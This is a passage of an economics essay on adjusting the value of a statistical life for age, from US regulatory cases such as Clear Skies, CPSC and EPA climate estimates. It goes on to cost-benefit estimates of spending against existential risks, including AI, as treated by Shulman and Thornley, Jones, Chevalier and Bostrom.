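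The fair innings argument is also more convincing when saving one person means losing another. Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten of the American Enterprise Institute imagined a fire chief with one pump who can save either 11 people in a nursing home or 10 toddlers, and concluded that he should save the toddlers. The Center for Effective Government replied that a real town would have enough pumps for both. This reply avoids the problem, because public money is limited, but the example does not fit Clear Skies very well either. If the bill failed, the savings would go to power companies and their customers, and no child would be safer.

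Adjusting the VSL for age can also be defended as respecting people's own choices. If seventy-year-olds would pay less than forty-year-olds for the same reduction in risk, a uniform VSL gives them more safety than they would buy for themselves, and they may have to help pay for it through their electricity bills. But it is hard to know what they would pay. The wage evidence stops at age 62, and the survey and medical-spending estimates for people in their mid-eighties differ by a factor of about 40. A 37 percent cut in the VSL is compatible with some of this evidence, but so is a much larger cut or almost none.

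Regulators do not follow willingness to pay consistently. Poorer people are generally willing to pay less for safety, yet EPA's main estimate did not vary by socioeconomic status, health or sex. Adjusting for age alone would therefore need further justification. Kniesner and Viscusi defend their single VSL, about $12 million in 2022 dollars, partly on the ground that the government should trade money for risk at the same rate for everyone. They add that an average reflects what society would pay if a rule's effects are spread across the population. This second reason does not apply to Clear Skies, because three quarters of the deaths avoided were among older people. The case for a single value there depends on equal treatment and on the poor quality of the alternatives. That case is reasonable, but accepting it may mean spending more on older people's safety than they would choose to spend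 themselves.

### Twice the value for a child

In 2023 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed a VSL of $11.6 million for adults and twice that, $23.2 million, for children. It had already doubled the value for children when it analyzed a safety standard for window blind cords. Even so, the costs exceeded the benefits, and the value for children would have had to triple to reverse that. The commission adopted the standard anyway, since the law does not require its rules to pass a cost-benefit test.

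Besides doubting the surveys of parents, Kniesner and Viscusi object that the value drops sharply on a person's eighteenth birthday. In 2022 dollars, it falls 75 percent, from the commission's $24.6 million to the $6.1 million that the wage curve gives at 18. But this comparison mixes two methods. Under the commission's own proposal, the value would fall 50 percent, to the adult value of $12.3 million. Even this smaller drop is hard to defend as a description of what anybody would pay.

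### The life-year rule in climate policy

EPA returned to age adjustment in 2023, in its estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases, which is the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton. Deaths are the largest part of that damage, and most of them are among people over 65. According to Kniesner and Viscusi's reconstruction of the method, EPA divided a standard VSL of $12.6 million in 2022 dollars by 38.6 years, the remaining life expectancy of a person of about 40. This gives $326,000 for each remaining year, whatever the person's age. The method is the life-year rule without any discounting of later years.

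The table gives the resulting values in millions of 2022 dollars. The last column shows the values from the VSLY formula given earlier, with the same starting VSL at 40 and a 3 percent discount rate.

| Age | EPA's rule | With later years discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 24.8 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 18.6 | 15.1 |
| 40 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| 60 | 7.2 | 8.9 |
| 70 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| 80 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

The value of a statistical life is 78 percent lower for an eighty-year-old than for a forty-year-old, a reduction more than twice as large as the one EPA abandoned in 2003. With discounting, the reduction would be 67 percent.

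Kniesner and Viscusi also criticize the rule for using the same value per year at every age, even though the VSLY in the wage data rises into the fifties. At age 20, the rule gives about three times the VSL that the wage data imply, while at 60 it gives $7.2 million, compared with $10.6 million from the wage data. Most of the deaths in the climate estimates are among older people, so the rule gives a lower social cost of emissions than a uniform VSL would.

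### US guidance since 2023

The budget office revised Circular A-4 in November 2023 but, by Kniesner and Viscusi's account, kept the advice to use a larger VSLY for senior citizens. In the revised circular, the office also asked agencies to value children's health at least as highly as adults' unless there was compelling evidence against doing so. In January 2025, President Trump directed the office in Executive Order 14192 to revoke this revision and reinstate the 2003 version, under which the VSL should not vary by age.

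For climate and air pollution, a larger change is that the government has stopped putting a dollar value on many of the deaths. Another executive order that month, number 14154, withdrew the estimates of the social cost of greenhouse gases that federal agencies had produced jointly. In May 2025 the budget office told agencies to leave such costs out of their analyses unless the law requires including them. In January 2026 EPA issued a rule on gas turbines without a dollar value for the health effects of fine particles and ozone, because it considered its earlier estimates too uncertain. In such an analysis, preventing a death from air pollution at any age adds nothing to the monetary benefits.

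## Applying these values to the risk of human extinction

Air pollution kills mostly older people, so using a lower VSL for them could greatly reduce the estimated benefits of Clear Skies. But human extinction would kill people of every age. The relevant figure is therefore the average VSL over the whole population, in which a high value at one age can offset a low value at another. Two recent calculations of how much to spend on reducing such risks use the US government's figures.

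### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* considers a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The package targets any event that kills at least 5 billion people, which may fall short of extinction. Shulman and Thornley use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates to derive a risk of 17 percent over a century, or about 1.85 percent over the next decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

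The package includes prototype vaccines, a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater, and research on AI safety. Its listed costs total about $320 billion over the decade, which Shulman and Thornley round up to $400 billion. They assume that it lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With a world population below 9 billion, each American's chance of dying in the catastrophe is at least five in nine, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

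The 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk is a judgment. If the reduction were half as large, the benefit would be $323 billion, which is less than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

Age affects how much of the benefit goes to people already alive. About 80 percent of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people who were alive in 2025, so their share of the benefit is about $517 billion. Counting life-years gives more weight to the young. If every life counted equally, the share would be nearer 90 percent, because only about a tenth of Americans in 2035 will be under ten. Either way, the benefit to people who were alive in 2025 exceeds the cost.

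The value assigned to each life-year makes more difference. Shulman and Thornley also calculate the benefit using $100,000 per life-year, which is closer to the figures used for medical treatments. The benefit then drops to $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000 per life-year, the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, though they believe many of its parts would still pass.

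### Jones's forty-year-old

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) considers only extinction caused by AI. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. How much to spend then depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In the paper's baseline, the 1 percent risk occurs once, after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

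In the model, spending on safety is optimal when another dollar of it is worth as much as another dollar of consumption. In the baseline, optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. It is 8.3 percent if a life is worth $5 million, or if a life is worth $10 million and the risk is 0.5 percent. These two cases give the same result because the formula multiplies the risk by the value of a life. Jones kept the same baseline in slides from August 2025.

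A twofold error in the VSL therefore affects the result no more than a twofold error in the risk, and estimates of AI risk differ by far more than that. When Jones varied all the main inputs at once in 10 million simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

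The $10 million is the value for a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live. When the risk arrives, this person is 50 and has 30 years left, so Jones lowers the value by a quarter, to $7.5 million. In effect, this applies the life-year rule. The wage curve adjusted for birth year peaks at 46 and gives almost the same VSL at 50 as at 40. If the value stays at $10 million, Jones's formula gives about 19 percent of GDP instead of 15.8 percent. The unadjusted wage estimates decline from age 40 to 50, but they compare people born in different years, whereas Jones follows one person through time.

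### The average over all ages

The table below is an illustrative calculation, not a published estimate. It uses three rules to average the VSL over the US population, with approximate age shares for the mid-2020s. The flat rule gives everyone $12 million. The life-year rule sets the VSL at $12 million at age 40 and does not discount future years. The inverted U approximates the wage curve in 2022 dollars and is constant below age 18 and above age 62. Values are in millions of dollars.

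| Age | Share of population | Flat | Life-year rule | Inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 22% | 12.0 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| 18–45 | 37% | 12.0 | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| 46–61 | 20% | 12.0 | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| 62 and over | 21% | 12.0 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| Average | | 12.0 | 12.5 | 10.1 |

The rules give very different values for children and older people, but their averages across the population are close. The average American is about 40, and remaining life expectancy falls almost linearly with age, so under the life-year rule the higher values for the young roughly offset the lower values for the old. Discounting later years at 3 percent would lower the life-year average to about $11 million.

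None of this changes the conclusion about the $400 billion package, which breaks even at a VSL of about $4.3 million. If the VSL does not decline before the risk arrives, Jones's formula gives 19 percent of GDP at a VSL of $10.1 million and 21 percent at $12.5 million.

The value assigned to children affects the average most, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Valuing every adult at $12 million and children at zero gives an average of $9.4 million. Raising the value for children to $24.6 million, the consumer safety commission's doubled value in 2022 dollars, brings the average to $14.8 million. A 37 percent discount for people over 65 lowers the average only 7 percent, to $11.2 million, whereas the same discount produced a 28 percent cut in Clear Skies. Even valuing everyone over 65 at zero would leave the average at $9.8 million.

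### From small risks to large ones

All these averages come from what people will pay for small changes in risk. Shepard and Zeckhauser warn that their value function holds only for small changes in survival, because after a large change people would replan their spending for the rest of their lives. The change in risk from the $400 billion package is small enough. It is a cut of 0.055 percentage points over ten years, or 5.5 in 100,000 a year, which is not much more than the yearly death rate of the manufacturing workers in the wage studies.

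Jones's case is harder because giving up 16 percent of income makes each remaining dollar matter more. The model accounts for this, and if it held the marginal utility of money fixed, the baseline would be about 21 percent of GDP. But the correction depends on an assumed utility function, and the wage data provide little evidence about sacrifices of this size.

Shepard and Zeckhauser also leave out heirs. This might not matter much for an ordinary death, since a parent can buy life insurance. But extinction would kill the children too and leave nobody to inherit. Someone who cares about his family should therefore pay more to prevent extinction than to prevent his own death alone, and adding up individual VSLs omits this extra amount.

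By contrast, the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner used only $50,000 per life for very small risks in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. People often ignore a danger of one in many millions, so a VSL estimated from dangerous jobs may overstate what they would pay to remove it. At $50,000 per life, the $400 billion package would be worth less than $5 billion.

A 1 percent risk is not minute, and Posner's figure of $50,000 per life is a poor guide to it. At that figure, a person would pay no more than $5 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, but real workers demand far more than that to accept such a risk. Even for truly tiny risks, there is no theoretical reason for the price per unit of risk to fall sharply, since the VSL is already the price of a vanishingly small change. People who neglect such risks may find them hard to grasp. Posner's figure might still predict what voters would support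 against a very improbable disaster.

In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that the benefits of averting several catastrophes cannot simply be added. Suppose society would give up 20 percent of its consumption to avert either of two disasters alone. With the curvature of utility that Jones uses, it would give up only 33 percent to avert both, not 40. If averting each disaster costs 18 percent of consumption, either project is worthwhile alone, but society should carry out only one, because after averting the first disaster it would give up only 16.7 percent to avert the second.

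Measures against the same danger can also overlap. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen infects over 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 percent. Safer research halves the first chance, and wastewater monitoring halves the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

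The interaction that Martin and Pindyck describe is negligible for a package that costs about 0.14 percent of GDP a year, but it matters at the scale of spending Jones considers. A government that calculated a separate double-digit share of GDP for each of AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and then added the shares, would spend too much.

### What governments spend

Actual budgets suggest much lower values. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025), a comment on Jones's study, examines US spending on asteroid defense, including the 2022 mission in which NASA deflected a harmless asteroid. Chevalier puts the yearly risk of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States, or to a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million and guesses that the spending halved it. By these figures, the spending saves about 4,000 American lives on average over ten years. It cost $3 billion, which implies a value of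 about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million.

The estimate is rough. About two fifths of the risk comes from smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, but the calculation assumes every impact would kill the whole population. Leaving those asteroids out would raise the implied value to about $1.2 million. The calculation also counts only ten years of a benefit that Chevalier treats as permanent, and counting more years would lower the implied value.

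The gap from the usual VSL is still large, but we can't infer what citizens would pay from a government budget. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defense to be a top priority for NASA. There are two reasons to expect too little spending, whatever people's lives are worth to them. A country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone else for free, so each government has a reason to leave the job to others. Voters also struggle to judge whether spending against a one-in-a-million risk is adequate. The asteroid figure is therefore better evidence of how much Congress is likely to spend than of how much it should.

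Chevalier also raises the possibility that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths. Many people have the opposite intuition. Each person's chance of dying is the same whether a tenth of the population is certain to die or there is a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, but the second case also risks losing everything that would have come afterwards.

### People not yet born

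Future people cannot pay for their own survival, so an analyst who wants to count them has to choose their value. Jones adds one future generation, as large as the present population, and values each member twice as much as a forty-year-old because a newborn has about twice as many years to live. This raises optimal spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP. If each future person counted the same as a forty-year-old today, optimal spending would be about 25 percent.

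A newborn is worth almost $24 million under the life-year rule and $6.1 million if the wage curve stays level below age 18, so the choice of age rule changes the value of each person about fourfold. But the number of future generations counted soon matters more than this difference. If thousands of them are given full weight, almost any reduction in extinction risk is worth its cost under either rule.

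Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not base policy on the full value of future lives, since doing so would demand extreme sacrifices that voters would reject. They would instead count what living people are willing to pay to benefit future generations. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization. This approach stays within ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it makes the value of future people depend entirely on how much the present generation cares about them.

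### When the danger might also lengthen lives

The comparison so far has counted survival only as something advanced AI puts at risk. But it might also cure diseases and slow aging, and then the number of years people have left becomes central.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a draft of an article published in 2024, Jones (2023) calculates the largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. The limit is 4.9 percent for a fairly risk-averse society and 1.9 percent for a more risk-averse one. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the limits rise to 29 and 26.5 percent, respectively.

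Extra consumption adds little to the satisfaction of people who are already rich, but extra years of life do not lose their value in this way. The model discounts future benefits each year by 1 percent plus the death rate. A steady benefit of one unit a year is therefore worth 1/0.02, or 50, at the old death rate of 1 percent, and 1/0.015, or 66.7, at the new rate of 0.5 percent. A 75 percent chance of 66.7 is worth 50, so the longer life alone would justify a 25 percent risk of losing everything.

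Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the extinction risk a society accepts. If AI immediately brings unlimited consumption and the discount rate is much lower, the less risk-averse society accepts a risk of only 3.1 percent when AI leaves death rates unchanged, but 91 percent when AI halves them, because all later generations would live longer too.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, extends the argument by supposing that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, could keep their death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching it then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This is the life-year rule at its most extreme, since it counts the thousandth year as fully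 as the next one. Discounting future years at 3 percent lowers the limit to about 44 percent.

Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer, and the answer depends heavily on age. If the risk starts at 50 percent and shrinks by a tenth each year, his formula, without discounting, gives a best delay of about nine years for someone with 40 expected years left. It is nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left and four months for someone with ten. Older people have less to lose and may not live to see a later launch. Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then being prepared to pause briefly before using it widely.

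The calculation leaves out future people, as Bostrom acknowledges. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the analysis from their perspective may never be done. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, considers the omission irresponsible because politicians and AI companies may act on the result without its caveats. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of extinction soon in return for living to 1,000, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. Bostrom does allow for people's concern for their relatives, but only relatives who are already alive. He argues that older people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels younger people's wish to save their parents.

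The basic model also does not distinguish between a gamble that has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone but otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years of life, and a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Few people who would consider the gamble would agree to the plan.

The evidence on willingness to pay gives a further reason for doubt. In the wage data, the VSL does not rise in proportion to remaining years even over an ordinary lifespan, so these data do not support valuing 1,400 years 35 times as much as 40 years. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once, though someone who simply counted years would consider the bet fair. His later models give extra years less weight, which makes the best delays somewhat longer. It is hard to know how much less weight they deserve,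 because there are no data on what people would actually pay for a thousand more years.
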